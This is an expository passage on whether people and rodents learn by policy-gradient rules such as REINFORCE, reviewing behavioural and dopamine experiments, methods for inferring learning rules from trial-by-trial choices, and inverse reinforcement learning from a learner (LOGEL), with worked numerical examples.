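Some people may not keep track of rewards over time. In the Iowa gambling task, people choose repeatedly from four decks that bring gains and losses, and the decks with the largest gains lose money in the long run. *Heterogeneity of strategy use in the Iowa gambling task* (Worthy, Hawthorne and Otto, 2012) compared reinforcement-learning models with win-stay, lose-shift, a rule by which people tend to keep the same deck after a gain and change decks after a loss. According to Shteingart and Loewenstein, the rule explained the choices of about half of the participants better than the reinforcement-learning models did.

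Most models of this task estimate the expected reward of each deck, so the comparison doesn't directly test policy-gradient learning. But REINFORCE can't imitate win-stay, lose-shift just by learning faster. With two equally likely options, a baseline of 0.5 and a learning rate of 4 (ten times the usual one), a win raises the chance of repeating the choice from 50% to 88%. If the same choice then loses, the chance falls only to 82%, because REINFORCE makes small changes to choices that are already likely. A person following win-stay, lose-shift would switch.

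*On Surprise, Change, and the Effect of Recent Outcomes* (Nevo and Erev, 2012) found in simple experiments and stock-market data that people are less likely to repeat a choice after a surprisingly good payoff. They are also less likely to repeat it when the option they rejected turns out surprisingly badly. Both outcomes should make a policy-gradient learner more likely to repeat the choice, since the prediction error is positive in the first case and the comparison favours the chosen option in the second.

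Nevo and Erev also found that outcomes before the most recent one all had similar effects on choice. This is easier to reconcile with REINFORCE, in which the effects of past rewards add up without fading. A value learner with a learning rate of 0.4 gives an outcome from five trials earlier only about 8% of the weight of the latest one. A value learner that averaged all past outcomes equally would also fit this finding, but neither it nor REINFORCE explains why the latest outcome would have the opposite effect from earlier ones.

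People may still have learned to leave after a surprising win from rewards in other settings. A forager whose bush needs a day to recover does better to fish the day after a large harvest. If people expect worse outcomes after a surprising win, they may be applying a policy that worked for them before. An experimenter could test this by making surprising wins reliably predict further wins and seeing whether people gradually stop leaving.

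Probability matching, such as choosing an option 70% of the time because it is rewarded 70% of the time, is another possible exception. A simple REINFORCE learner would on average keep moving towards the better option instead of settling at 70%. Shteingart and Loewenstein report that researchers have argued for over half a century about whether people match or learn to choose the better option every time. They suggest that results vary so much partly because participants bring different assumptions to the same task.

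### Steering people's choices

Most of these comparisons measure how well each model fits choices that people have already made. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From Choice Architecture to Choice Engineering*, proposed the more demanding task of using such models to design rewards that steer people towards a target option. A flexible model can fit existing data even if it is wrong about how people respond to rewards, but it will then steer them badly.

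Such a test could separate win-stay, lose-shift from REINFORCE. Suppose that options A and B must each pay on exactly 25 of 100 trials, and the designer wants people to choose A. The designer makes A pay on trials 1 to 25 and B on trials 2 to 26. A person who strictly follows win-stay, lose-shift finds A by the second trial, keeps winning and never sees B pay. Once the payments stop, this person alternates between the options, choosing A 62 or 63 times in all. A REINFORCE learner with a fixed baseline would choose A only slightly more than half the time on average, because both options pay on trials 2 to 25 and the learner reinforces whichever one it happens to try.

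*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) reports a competition in which researchers designed reward schedules to influence people's repeated choices between two options. They used either quantitative models or general psychological principles, and a schedule based on a quantitative model had the strongest effect. This shows that such models can predict behaviour well enough to influence it, but not that people learn by policy gradient. A model can also be useful for influencing choices if it combines several heuristics, or if it predicts the effect of early rewards correctly but gets much else wrong.

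### A slower process underneath

Someone who thinks people learn by policy gradients could reply that memory, planning and heuristics govern early choices while a gradient process slowly adjusts preferences. An earlier experiment offers some support for such a slow process. In *The Tortoise and the Hare*, Collins (2018) taught 85 people which key to press for each picture, in sets of three and six pictures. She then gave them an unrelated memory task and, more than ten minutes after the learning phase, tested them on 54 of the pictures without warning or feedback.

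People learned the sets of three pictures faster and more accurately, but they later remembered the answers for the sets of six better. Working memory could hardly have held 54 answers for that long, so a slower system must have stored them, and that system learned more when the task was harder.

Collins suggests that working memory weakens slow learning by making rewards less surprising. Suppose the slow process expects a reward of 0.4 for a key, while working memory has stored the key as correct and expects 1. If working memory has 80% of the weight in the combined expectation, that expectation is 0.88, and a correct answer produces a prediction error of 0.12 instead of 0.6. A policy-gradient learner could behave similarly if its baseline came from working memory, since it would learn almost nothing from rewards it fully expected. A model in which working memory lowers the slow learning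 rate fitted people's choices equally well, but Collins reports that brain recordings support the first explanation.

The mistakes in the delayed test fit a gradient process less well. When people had tried one wrong key more often than the other, 73% of their mistakes repeated the key they had pressed more. A learner that became less likely to press a key after each failure should have avoided that key. A habit of repeating key presses explains this more naturally, although people may also have had a lasting preference for certain keys.

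To detect a gradient process underlying a habit, experimenters need to separate how often people make a choice from how often it is rewarded. They could show people pictures and tell them which of two keys to press, so that each person presses both keys equally often for every picture but gets more reward for one of them. In a delayed test without feedback, a pure habit learner would choose both keys equally often, while a gradient learner would prefer the one that had brought more reward. Long-term memory of the rewards could produce the same preference, so experimenters would also need to vary how much people expected each reward. If surprising rewards changed later choices more than expected rewards of the same size, even when people remembered both equally well, a slow process would be learning from prediction errors. Experimenters could then pair the options in new ways to help show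 whether that process had stored values or preferences.

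## Estimating the learning rule from trial-by-trial records

The experiments described so far test predictions that researchers chose in advance, such as whether people avoid a key after it has failed. If one learner makes enough choices, researchers can instead estimate how each choice and its result changed the policy. Most of this work uses mice and rats, which practise a new task for thousands of trials without instructions.

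### A policy with drifting weights

*Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making* (Ashwood, Roy and colleagues, 2020) presents a method of this kind for two-choice tasks. In the main task, a mouse sees a striped pattern on the left or right of a screen and turns a wheel to report the side. It gets water if it answers correctly.

The method starts by assuming a form for the policy. If s is the contrast of the pattern, counted as negative when the pattern is on the left, then

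P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₀ + w₁s)))

The weight w₀ is the mouse's bias towards the right, and w₁ is its sensitivity to the pattern. A mouse with w₀ = 0.5 and w₁ = 2 goes right 82% of the time when a pattern of contrast 0.5 appears on the right, and 38% of the time when it appears on the left.

Both weights then change after every trial:

new weight = old weight + learning + noise

The learning part of each weight change comes from a candidate rule. Under REINFORCE, choosing right changes each weight by α(r − b)(1 − P(right))x, where x is 1 for the bias and s for the sensitivity. The noise is a random step drawn from a normal distribution, and it accounts for any change in the weights that the rule doesn't explain.

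Nobody can observe the weights, so a computer searches for the path of weights that best fits the mouse's choices without straying far from the steps the rule predicts. It then adjusts the learning rates, baselines and noise level to make the record of choices as probable as possible. Repeating this for several rules shows which one fits the record best, after a penalty for extra parameters.

### What the rodents' choices showed

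Ashwood and colleagues applied the method to the first 6,000 trials from each of 13 mice. Over those trials, most of the mice went from guessing to at least 70% correct on the easy patterns. The researchers compared four models: no learning, REINFORCE with one learning rate, REINFORCE with a separate rate for each weight, and REINFORCE with separate rates and baselines.

The last model did best. On average, 92% of the weight change lay along the direction it predicted, compared with 30% for REINFORCE with a single rate and no baseline. In 19 rats that learned to compare the loudness of two tones, the model with baselines again accounted for most of the weight change in more than half of the animals.

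These percentages measure the share of the squared change that lies along the predicted line, so a step in exactly the wrong direction counts in full. With two weights, random steps equally likely in every direction would score 50%. When Ashwood and colleagues simulated a mouse that used REINFORCE, with noise added, the share was only 53%. They also found that every model recovered nearly the same path of weights from simulated choices. But the split between learning and noise varied greatly with the model, so the 92% means little unless the assumed rule is right.

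They also tried two other rules. One follows the exact gradient for each trial, averaged over both possible choices. The other learns only from which side was correct, ignoring what the mouse did, which makes it the closest this task has to error-based learning. REINFORCE with baselines fitted more of the mice better, though the best rule varied considerably between animals. They did not test a value-based learner.

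The mice also adjusted their bias faster than their sensitivity, and Ashwood and colleagues conclude that simple gradient ascent can't explain the path the mice took. That conclusion holds for the plain gradient in these two weights, but the mice could still be following a gradient under a different metric. Giving each weight its own learning rate amounts to such a change of metric, as in Haith's cursor simulation. Ashwood and colleagues did not fit a natural-gradient rule.

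### Learning the wrong thing from mistakes

The fitted baselines were often negative, as if the mice expected less than no reward, so they became more likely to repeat their mistakes.

The table shows how the sensitivity changes after a full-contrast pattern, for a mouse that is right half the time and has a learning rate of 0.4. Positive numbers are improvements.

| Baseline | After a correct choice | After an error | Average |
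|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 0 | +0.20 | 0 | +0.10 |
| −0.5 | +0.30 | −0.10 | +0.10 |

Ashwood and colleagues write that the mice's updates do not go in the direction that maximises expected reward. That is true of single trials, but the average update is the same in every row, because a constant baseline does not change it. A mouse with a negative baseline still improves, but less steadily, and at 90% accuracy one error undoes what it learned from three correct choices.

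A negative baseline could also reflect a habit. If b = −0.5, the factor (r − b) is r + 0.5, so the update is ordinary REINFORCE with a baseline of zero plus a process that strengthens every choice by the same rule, whatever the result. This second part is much like the habit that Collins found in people. We can't tell from choices alone whether a mouse has strange expectations or a habit, because the same equation describes both.

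Geadah and Pillow (2025), in *Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning*, repeated the analysis with 31 mice, which typically trained for 22 days. They still found a negative baseline with a policy that also took account of the previous choice and the previous correct side, so a tendency to repeat the last choice could not by itself explain the result. The mice also did worse after errors than they would have if their errors had been randomly ordered. That fits a negative baseline, but errors also cluster when an animal loses interest for a while.

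Individual mice learned one side faster than the other, but as a group they favored neither left nor right. When Geadah and Pillow let the learning rate drift, it changed considerably over training, in ways that varied between mice.

They also compared policy-gradient learning with a standard value-based model in which the mouse is unsure what it saw, a comparison Ashwood and colleagues had left out. With the same number of weights, policy-gradient learning explained the mice's choices significantly better. Geadah and Pillow show that the two models can have the same choice policy, so the difference must come from how the models learn. They also note that the models treat noise differently. In the value-based model, random variation comes from misperceiving the pattern, whereas the policy-gradient model has a more flexible noise term that can absorb almost any drift, which may account for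 some of its advantage. The study included only mice that had eventually mastered the task.

### Dopamine as a learning rate

Choice records can't show what signal drives the updates. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) recorded and manipulated dopamine while mice learned. A tone sounded for half a second, and a second later a drop of sweetened water arrived whatever the mouse did. Over about 800 trials, the mice learned to collect the water sooner, partly by starting to lick before it came.

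Coddington and colleagues first compared two simple models with the same number of free parameters. One learned how much reward the tone predicted. The other used a REINFORCE-type rule to make licking more or less likely, depending on how quickly the mouse had collected the water. The second fitted the early licking of nine mice significantly better. However, the models differed in what counted as reward as well as in the learning rule. A value-based model whose reward also depended on speed might have fitted better.

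They then built a larger policy-learning network, which controlled simulated licking. The network compared how quickly it had collected the water with its expected performance. This performance error determined the direction of each change, and a separate signal modelled on dopamine determined its size. Dopamine in this model therefore sets the learning rate (α in REINFORCE), whereas in most accounts it carries the prediction error (r − b).

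Mice with larger dopamine responses to water in the first 100 trials tended to be slower to collect it at the end of training (a correlation of 0.81 across nine mice). This is hard to reconcile with dopamine as an error signal. In the network, a strong initial reaction to the water produced a large dopamine signal but slowed the learning of early licking.

The more decisive test used light to activate the mice's dopamine neurons as the water arrived, roughly doubling the natural response. Five mice received this stimulation only on trials when they had licked early, and six only on trials when they had not. The first group came to lick early less often than the second, the opposite of what should happen if dopamine simply reinforces whatever the animal has just done.

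A small example shows how a learning rate could have this effect. A mouse that already licks early tends to do slightly worse than it expects, and one that doesn't tends to do slightly better. Suppose the average performance error is −0.1 on 50 trials with early licking and +0.2 on 50 trials without it, and each error raises or lowers early licking in proportion to its size.

| Stimulation | Total push towards early licking |
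|---|---|
| None | −5 + 10 = +5 |
| Doubles the learning rate on trials with early licking | −10 + 10 = 0 |
| Doubles the learning rate on trials without it | −5 + 20 = +15 |
| Adds 0.2 to the error on trials with early licking | +5 + 10 = +15 |

The mice's behavior matched the second and third rows. But four other mice received stimulation several times stronger than a natural response on trials when they licked early, and they licked early more often, as in the last row. Coddington and colleagues suggest that such strong stimulation, which is common in the field, also acts as an error signal. Earlier experiments that seemed to show that dopamine updates learned values may therefore have used unnaturally large signals.

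These results support policy learning but complicate the synaptic claim. If dopamine sets only the size of each change, another signal must determine its direction. The groups were also small, and the mice learned one simple response.

Which learning rule fits best also depends on the task. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025) reports on mice choosing between two options whose rewards switched from time to time. Models that updated beliefs about which option was currently good fit both the mice's choices and their dopamine release better than standard reinforcement learning models did. A mouse that has learned that the options switch can change its mind after a few results, unlike a mouse encountering a tone and water for the first time.

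### Letting a network find the rule

All these comparisons are between rules that researchers thought of in advance. In *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks*, Liu, Geadah and Pillow (2025) kept the policy with drifting weights but replaced the update formula with a neural network. The network receives the current weights, the stimulus, the choice and the reward, and outputs a change in the weights. A second version also has a memory of earlier trials. They trained the network to make the resulting policy predict the animals' choices as well as possible.

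In simulations, the method recovered REINFORCE without being given its formula, and more data made the recovery more accurate. When the simulated rule depended on earlier trials, only the version of the method with memory recovered it.

Liu and colleagues then fitted the networks to one set of mice and tested them on others. They also included a different kind of model, developed by Ji-An, Benna and Mattar in *Discovering Cognitive Strategies with Tiny Recurrent Neural Networks*. It predicts choices directly with a very small network, without separating the policy from the learning rule. In the table, numbers closer to zero mean better predictions.

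| Model | Log-likelihood on new mice |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE with no negative baselines allowed | −68,532 |
| REINFORCE | −60,576 |
| Tiny network that predicts choices directly | −60,564 |
| Network rule without memory | −60,360 |
| Network rule with memory | −59,892 |

The network with memory scored reliably better than REINFORCE, but only by about 1%. Ruling out negative baselines made the score 13% worse. For these mice, then, what happens after an error matters far more than the exact shape of the rule, and REINFORCE with a suitable baseline is a reasonable approximation.

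The mice's weights changed more when the preceding trials had all been rewarded than when none had. A learner whose baseline is a running average of rewards should do the opposite, because another reward is less surprising after a run of them. The mice may have been more engaged when rewards were frequent. Alternatively, a trace of earlier choices may have persisted, allowing one reward to strengthen several of them.

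Liu and colleagues had to pool data across mice to get enough, so the rule they found may not describe any one animal. If half the mice learned only from successes and half only from errors, the pooled rule would show weak learning from both. Training networks from different starting points also produced somewhat different rules that predicted the choices about equally well, although the negative baseline and the dependence on earlier rewards appeared each time. The method also relies on the assumed form of the policy. It did much worse when Liu and colleagues simulated animals that combined information by multiplying instead of adding.

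### Checking that the true rule can win

The best-fitting rule may still be wrong, because the data may not be enough to distinguish the rules. Researchers can check this with model recovery. For each candidate rule, they simulate a learner that uses it on the same task, for the same number of trials as the real participants, and then fit every rule to the simulated choices. If the rule that generated the choices usually fits best, researchers can use the experiment to identify it. If REINFORCE often fits a value learner's choices best, then finding that it best fits the real data is only weak evidence that people use it.

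Ashwood and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials from each of their four main models, and in every case the model that had generated the choices fitted best. This suggests that the method can distinguish between kinds of REINFORCE. The test did not show whether it can distinguish them from value learners, planners or habits, which were not among the candidates. They also recovered the product of the learning rate and the baseline more reliably than the baseline itself, so the signs of individual mice's baselines are more trustworthy than the exact values.

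Suppose two learning rules predict choice probabilities that are near 50% and differ by δ. If one of the rules is true, each trial adds about 2δ² to the expected difference in log-likelihood. Odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the true rule require a difference of about 3, which takes roughly 1.5/δ² trials.

| Typical difference between the rules' predictions | Trials needed for 20 to 1 odds |
|---|---|
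| 10 percentage points | 150 |
| 5 percentage points | 600 |
| 1 percentage point | 15,000 |

This assumes the experimenter knows every parameter. In practice, adjusting a rule's learning rate can make its predictions more like those of the other rules, so the differences shrink and telling the rules apart takes more trials.

### What carries over to people

The rodent studies are some of the best evidence that an animal learning a new task follows something like REINFORCE, but there are reasons to hesitate before applying them to people. People can be told which side to report and would need only a handful of trials to learn what took these mice thousands, which would leave almost no gradual learning to measure.

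People also use working memory in such tasks. In *Adolescent and adult mice use both incremental reinforcement learning and short term memory*, mice learned which of two responses went with each of several stimuli. They used reinforcement learning and simple strategies based on the previous trial, but not the kind of working memory that helps people in the picture task. A process that dominates learning in mice might therefore be only a small part of how people learn.

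*What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (2025) notes that performance often jumps suddenly even in animals, including when the rule is new to them. A method that splits change into a gradual learning rule and random noise would have to treat most of such a jump as noise.

Coddington and colleagues say that their result agrees with earlier comparisons in people, one in a foraging task and one in sensorimotor adaptation. The adaptation comparison needs care because people adapting to distorted vision respond to the direction of their errors.

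The methods should carry over to human learning better than the results. Liu and colleagues cite several studies that fitted flexible models to human choices, including one in which language models proposed the formulas. But they say this work has generally used bandit tasks, where people adapt to changing rewards in a familiar setting. Movement skills look more promising, because a skittles player improves gradually over many throws and each throw gives more information than a left-or-right choice. A version of Ashwood's method could estimate how the player's aim shifts after each throw and whether the shift depends on the score, the direction of the miss or both.

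### Manipulations that separate the accounts

Better statistical methods can't distinguish learning rules that predict the same choices, so experimenters also need tasks in which the predictions differ. The table covers five kinds of learner. Two use policy gradients. The other three are a value learner that stores absolute payoffs, an error-based learner that assumes its hand moves the cursor in the usual direction, and a learner that remembers what worked last.

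| Manipulation | Plain gradient | Natural gradient | Value-based | Error-based | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the size of each miss but hide its direction | no change | no change | no change | stops learning | no change |
| Reverse vision with a mirror | error falls | error falls | error falls | error grows at first | error falls once a good movement turns up |
| Increase exploration where reward rises in a straight line | same speed | faster | usually faster | same speed | may find a good movement sooner |
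| Swap the rewards once the learner makes one choice 98% of the time | about 70 trials to return to 50% | about 10 trials | about 4 trials | no prediction | 1 or 2 trials |
| Force a few choices of an option that pays its usual 0.4 when the average is 0.5 | option becomes less likely | option becomes less likely | no change | no prediction | no change |
| Pair the clear winner of a poor pair with the narrow winner of a rich one | prefers the first | prefers the first | prefers the second | no prediction | prefers the second if it recalls the payoffs |
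| Add items to remember | no change | no change | no change | no change | slower learning |

The fourth row assumes a learning rate of 0.4 and two options, one always rewarded and the other never, that then swap. The two gradients differ in this row because only the plain gradient's average step shrinks as a choice becomes nearly certain. The numbers are average updates, and individual learners would vary widely around them.

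Forced choices would also reveal a habit, because a learner that strengthens whatever it does would become more likely to choose the poor option. The test works only if people learn from forced choices as they do from free ones, and it works for only a few trials, before their average reward falls to 0.4.

No single row separates all five accounts, and people may combine several of them. A learner with both a good memory and a slow gradient process would return to 50% quickly after the rewards swapped, making the gradient process undetectable. Combining manipulations would help. For example, adding items to remember before swapping the rewards would weaken memory's contribution and make the gradient process easier to measure.

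Brain recordings could provide another test. *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (2022) trained simulated networks to move a cursor, then changed how their activity controlled it. Networks that relearned the task from errors changed their activity differently from networks that relearned it from rewards, so the activity showed which rule had trained them. In a real brain–machine interface, the experimenter also chooses how brain activity moves the cursor, and so knows which changes in activity would improve performance. This is very hard to know for arm movements.

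## Inferring a learner's goals by assuming gradient steps

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew the reward and tried to work out the learning rule. An observer who wants to infer a person's goals has the opposite problem, because he can see her behaviour change but not the reward behind it. If he assumes a learning rule, each change becomes evidence about the reward. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) introduced this problem. A year later, Ramponi and colleagues proposed LOGEL, which assumes that the learner follows a policy gradient.

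### Why methods built for experts misread a learner

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that this problem has no single answer, because several rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, since it makes every behaviour equally good. Each method therefore needs another principle for choosing among rewards.

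The computer scientists Ng and Russell proposed an early method in 2000 and hoped such methods would help model how people and animals learn. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), their method looked for a reward under which the expert's behaviour beats every alternative by a margin. If the method treated a beginner as the expert, it would look for a reward under which her early mistakes are better than anything she does later.

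Later methods allow for noise by assuming that people choose better options more often, but not always. This doesn't solve the problem, because a beginner's mistakes aren't random slips around the best behaviour. Suppose a person chooses repeatedly among options A, B and C, which give rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Out of habit, she starts by choosing them 20%, 60% and 20% of the time. An observer who treats her as a slightly noisy expert will conclude that she likes B best. If she learns by exact gradient steps with a learning rate of 1, she will still choose B more often than A after three steps, even though her probability of choosing A rises with each step.

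A learner also reveals things that an expert doesn't. Ramponi and colleagues give the example of a driver learning a new circuit, who gets into dangerous situations that an expert would avoid. By watching her learn to stay out of them, an observer can find out what she wants to avoid as well as what she wants to achieve.

### Learning from a Learner

Jacq and colleagues describe a Frenchman, Bob, who watches his friend Alice learn a Japanese board game by playing against her grandfather. Nobody can explain the rules to him because he speaks no Japanese, but he can see Alice's strategy improve. The researchers ask whether Bob could work out the game well enough to beat both of them.

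Their method assumes that the learner values variety as well as reward, so she maximises her expected return plus τ times the entropy of her choices. It also assumes that she improves by *soft policy improvement*. She works out Q(s, a), the expected return of each action under her current policy, with the bonus for variety included. Her new policy is

π₂(a|s) ∝ exp( Q(s, a) / τ )

Taking logarithms shows that τ log π₂(a|s) equals Q(s, a) minus a constant for each situation. In a task with one choice and an immediate reward, Q is just the reward, so the observer can read the rewards off the new choice probabilities, up to a constant. In longer tasks Q also includes later rewards, and the observer has to remove them. Jacq and colleagues proved that the following reward explains the improvement:

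r(s, a) = τ log π₂(a|s) + τγ E[ D(s′) ]

Here s′ is the next situation, and D(s′) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies in that situation, which measures how much the policy has changed.

This reward can differ from the true one by a *shaping* term, f(s) − γE[f(s′)], where f can be any function of the situation. The value of f subtracted on entering a situation is added back on leaving it. After discounting, the shaping terms therefore add up to the same total whichever route the learner takes, so they don't affect which behaviour is best. They can matter if the task changes, however, because they depend on where each action leads.

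Jacq and colleagues first tested the method in a small simulated grid. When the observer knew the policies exactly, it needed to see only one improvement, in which the learner's score rose from −19.7 to 0.72. A new agent trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the highest possible. They then gave the observer only 1,000 sampled actions from each policy and tried learners that used other rules.

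| Learner | Policy changes | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the best policy | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did better than the learner in every case except Q-learning, where the difference in their scores was small compared with the variation between runs. It did so even though it assumed τ was 0.7 when the true value was 0.3.

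The method also worked on three of four simulated robots. On a scale where 0 is the learner's first policy and 1 its last observed one, the observer scored 1.54 with an arm, 1.40 with a two-legged runner and 1.53 with a four-legged walker. The observer started from a copy of the learner's last policy and practised for about two million more steps, so some of its lead over the learner came from that practice. But it practised on the recovered reward, which would have made it worse if that reward had been badly wrong. This may have happened with the fourth robot, a one-legged hopper, where the observer scored −0.99. The hopper often fell over early in training, and Jacq and colleagues suspect that the observer inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding.

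### From a change in behaviour to a reward

Ramponi and colleagues object to assuming that a learner improves steadily, because many algorithms don't and people make mistakes that can set them back. LOGEL instead assumes that the learner takes gradient steps. For people, this assumption is based on the review by Shteingart and Loewenstein.

The observer begins by choosing a list of features that the learner might care about, such as a driver's speed and the time she spends off the track. LOGEL assumes that her reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights w. Let ψ(θ) be the list of feature totals, discounted over time, that a policy with parameters θ produces on average. Her expected return is then

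J(θ) = w · ψ(θ)

The observer doesn't need to know the weights to work out how each feature total would change if each policy parameter changed slightly. Let G be the table of these slopes, with a row for each parameter and a column for each feature. The policy gradient is then Gw, and a gradient learner's parameters change by

Δ = α G w

where α is the learning rate. An expert has nothing left to improve, so her gradient is zero, and some earlier methods looked for a reward that makes it zero. LOGEL looks for one that makes it match the observed change.

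If the observer sees several changes, no single set of weights is likely to explain all of them exactly. LOGEL chooses the weights that minimise the total squared mismatch,

Σ ‖ Δₜ − αₜ Gₜ w ‖²

where t numbers the changes. This is an ordinary least-squares problem. Setting its derivative to zero gives

ŵ = ( Σ αₜ² GₜᵀGₜ )⁻¹ Σ αₜ GₜᵀΔₜ

The formula works only if the matrix in the first bracket is invertible, which means that every combination of features must affect the gradient. If it isn't, the observer can add a small multiple λ of the identity matrix to the bracket, which favours smaller weights.

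### An example with three options

Take options that pay 1, 0 and 0 again, but suppose that the learner starts by choosing each a third of the time. She has a softmax policy with one preference per option and a learning rate of 1. The observer uses one feature per option, which is 1 when she chooses that option and 0 otherwise, so the weights are simply the rewards. The slopes are

G = [ 2/9, −1/9, −1/9 ; −1/9, 2/9, −1/9 ; −1/9, −1/9, 2/9 ]

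Raising one preference by a small amount increases the chance of choosing that option by 2/9 of that amount and reduces the chance of choosing each other option by 1/9 of it. The true weights are 1, 0 and 0, so the learner's preferences change by the first column of G, which is 2/9, −1/9 and −1/9.

The observer sees this change and has to work backwards. Each row of G adds up to zero, so adding the same amount to every reward has no effect on the learner, and the matrix in the formula has no inverse. With the extra λ, the estimate is

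ŵ = 3Δ / (1 + 9λ)

As λ approaches zero, this approaches 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3, which are the true rewards minus their average of 1/3. A λ of 0.01 would shrink all three towards zero by about 8% without changing their order.

The observer has learned that the first option is worth 1 more than the others, but rewards of 5, 4 and 4, or −9, −10 and −10, would have produced exactly the same change. The missing constant doesn't matter if the learner has to choose one of these three options, but it would matter to someone deciding whether to offer her a fourth option or the chance to stop.

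The learner in the earlier example started with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. One gradient step changes these probabilities to 24.5%, 55.5% and 20.0%. The table shows what different observers would infer, with the average reward set to zero and both τ and the expert's softmax slope set to 1.

| What the observer assumes | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| She started as a slightly noisy expert | −0.37 | 0.73 | −0.37 |
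| She has just made a soft policy improvement | −0.21 | 0.61 | −0.41 |
| She has just taken a gradient step | 0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

Only the last row is correct. The method of Jacq and colleagues goes wrong here because it assumes a soft policy improvement, which would have taken her straight to her final policy whatever her old habits were. The observer therefore mistakes what remains of her habit for a preference.

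The example favours LOGEL because the learner actually took a gradient step. If she had made a soft policy improvement instead, LOGEL would have correctly inferred that she liked A best, but wrongly inferred that she liked B less than C, even though B and C give the same reward. If the starting probabilities are equal, either method ranks the options correctly for either learner.

### When the observer sees only behaviour

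Nobody can observe a person's policy parameters or learning rate, so the full version of LOGEL estimates both. The observer needs a batch of behaviour from each stage of learning. For each batch, it finds the policy parameters that make the recorded actions most probable, which is called behavioural cloning. The changes Δ are the differences between successive estimates. The observer estimates the slopes G from the same recordings, using the REINFORCE formula with each feature in place of the reward.

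That leaves the weights and the learning rates, which the observer estimates in turn. It guesses the learning rates, solves for the weights, uses those weights to improve the learning rates, and repeats until the numbers settle. With the weights fixed, the best learning rate for each change is

αₜ = (gₜ · Δₜ) / (gₜ · gₜ), where gₜ = Gₜ w

unless this falls below a small positive minimum, in which case LOGEL uses the minimum. Without the minimum, the observer couldn't tell a learner who was moving towards a reward from one who was moving away from its opposite, because reversing the signs of the weights and the learning rates leaves the fit unchanged.

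Doubling all the weights and halving all the learning rates doesn't change the fit either, so LOGEL can recover only the relative sizes of the weights. It can't distinguish a person who cares a lot and learns slowly from one who cares a little and learns quickly. Because each change has its own learning rate, the method also relies on the directions of the changes and ignores how fast the person learns at different stages. If a change goes against the gradient, the observer assumes the person hardly learned at that stage.

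Cloning requires a lot of data. In the three-option example, a single step from equal probabilities raises the chance of choosing the first option from 33% to 41%. If the observer knows the learning rate and sees 100 choices before the step and 100 after, the estimate of that option's reward has a standard error of about 0.59, nearly as large as the true value of 0.67. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 3,500 choices at each stage, and the learner would have to make each set of choices without learning from them.

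Jacq and colleagues trained their simulated robots by proximal policy optimization partly because it collects a large batch of behaviour with a fixed policy before each update. They note that inferring a learner's goals is harder if the learner updates after every action. People may well learn from every attempt, which would make their goals harder to infer.

### What the error bounds depend on

Ramponi and colleagues proved two bounds on the error in the recovered weights. The first assumes that the observer knows the policy parameters and learning rates but has to estimate the slopes. Leaving out constants, the error is at most about

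(1/λ) √(dq/n) [ √(log(dq)/m) + √(dq) ]

where n is the number of recorded trajectories per policy, m the number of changes, d the number of policy parameters and q the number of features. Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the estimated GᵀG, added up over the changes. It is large when every combination of features has a clear effect on the gradient, and zero when some combination has none, as in the three-option example.

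Recording four times as many trajectories roughly halves the bound. Observing a larger number of changes reduces only the first term in the square brackets. Ramponi and colleagues warn that the rest is a bias that only better estimates of the slopes can remove. In their simulations, this bias didn't seem to affect the recovered weights.

The second bound covers a single change in the learner's policy, which is a bell curve that the observer has to estimate by imitating her behavior. This bound also shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, and it grows if the learner encounters too few kinds of situations for the observer to estimate her policy accurately.

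Both bounds get worse when the gradient carries little information about some of the features, which happens as the learner becomes an expert. Suppose she now chooses the first of the three options 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The slope used to infer the difference between the two rare options has fallen from 1/3 to 1/100, so the same error in measuring her preferences causes an error 33 times as large in the inferred difference. LOGEL works best at the stage of learning where methods for experts work worst, and it has less information to use as she improves.

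Neither bound has a term for a learner who doesn't follow the gradient. If she learns another way, more data will make the observer more certain of its answer, but that answer won't necessarily be correct.

### The simulated learners

Ramponi and colleagues tested LOGEL in a grid with five areas, where the learner's reward weights were −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. In the first experiment, the learner used G(PO)MDP, an algorithm related to REINFORCE, and the observer knew its policy parameters. With enough recorded behaviour, the observer recovered the weights from a single change to the policy. With only five short trajectories per policy, it needed several.

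In the second experiment, the observer had to estimate the policies, and the learner used one of four algorithms: G(PO)MDP, Q-learning, soft policy improvement or soft value iteration. LOGEL recovered the weights in all four cases, although only G(PO)MDP follows the policy gradient. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed with the G(PO)MDP learner, and it needed more policy changes than LOGEL did when the learner used Q-learning or soft value iteration.

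Ramponi and colleagues justify using LOGEL on such learners by citing proofs that Q-learning and value iteration are closely connected to policy gradients. The three-option example shows one such connection. If a value learner starts with equal estimates, a softmax slope of 1 and a learning rate of 1, it tries each option a third of the time. On average, its first update therefore raises the estimate for the first option by 1/3 more than the others. Relative to their average, the estimates change by 2/9, −1/9 and −1/9, exactly as the policy-gradient learner's preferences did. An observer who wrongly assumed a gradient step would still recover the right rewards. The two learners diverge after that first update, so the example doesn't guarantee that LOGEL will work for value learners in general.

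The last experiments used two of the simulated robots, the arm and the hopper, which again learned by proximal policy optimization. The observer saw updates 10 to 20 because the earlier ones were too noisy. LOGEL found a useful reward for both robots, though an agent trained on the arm's recovered reward learned more slowly than the original learner. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed again on the hopper.

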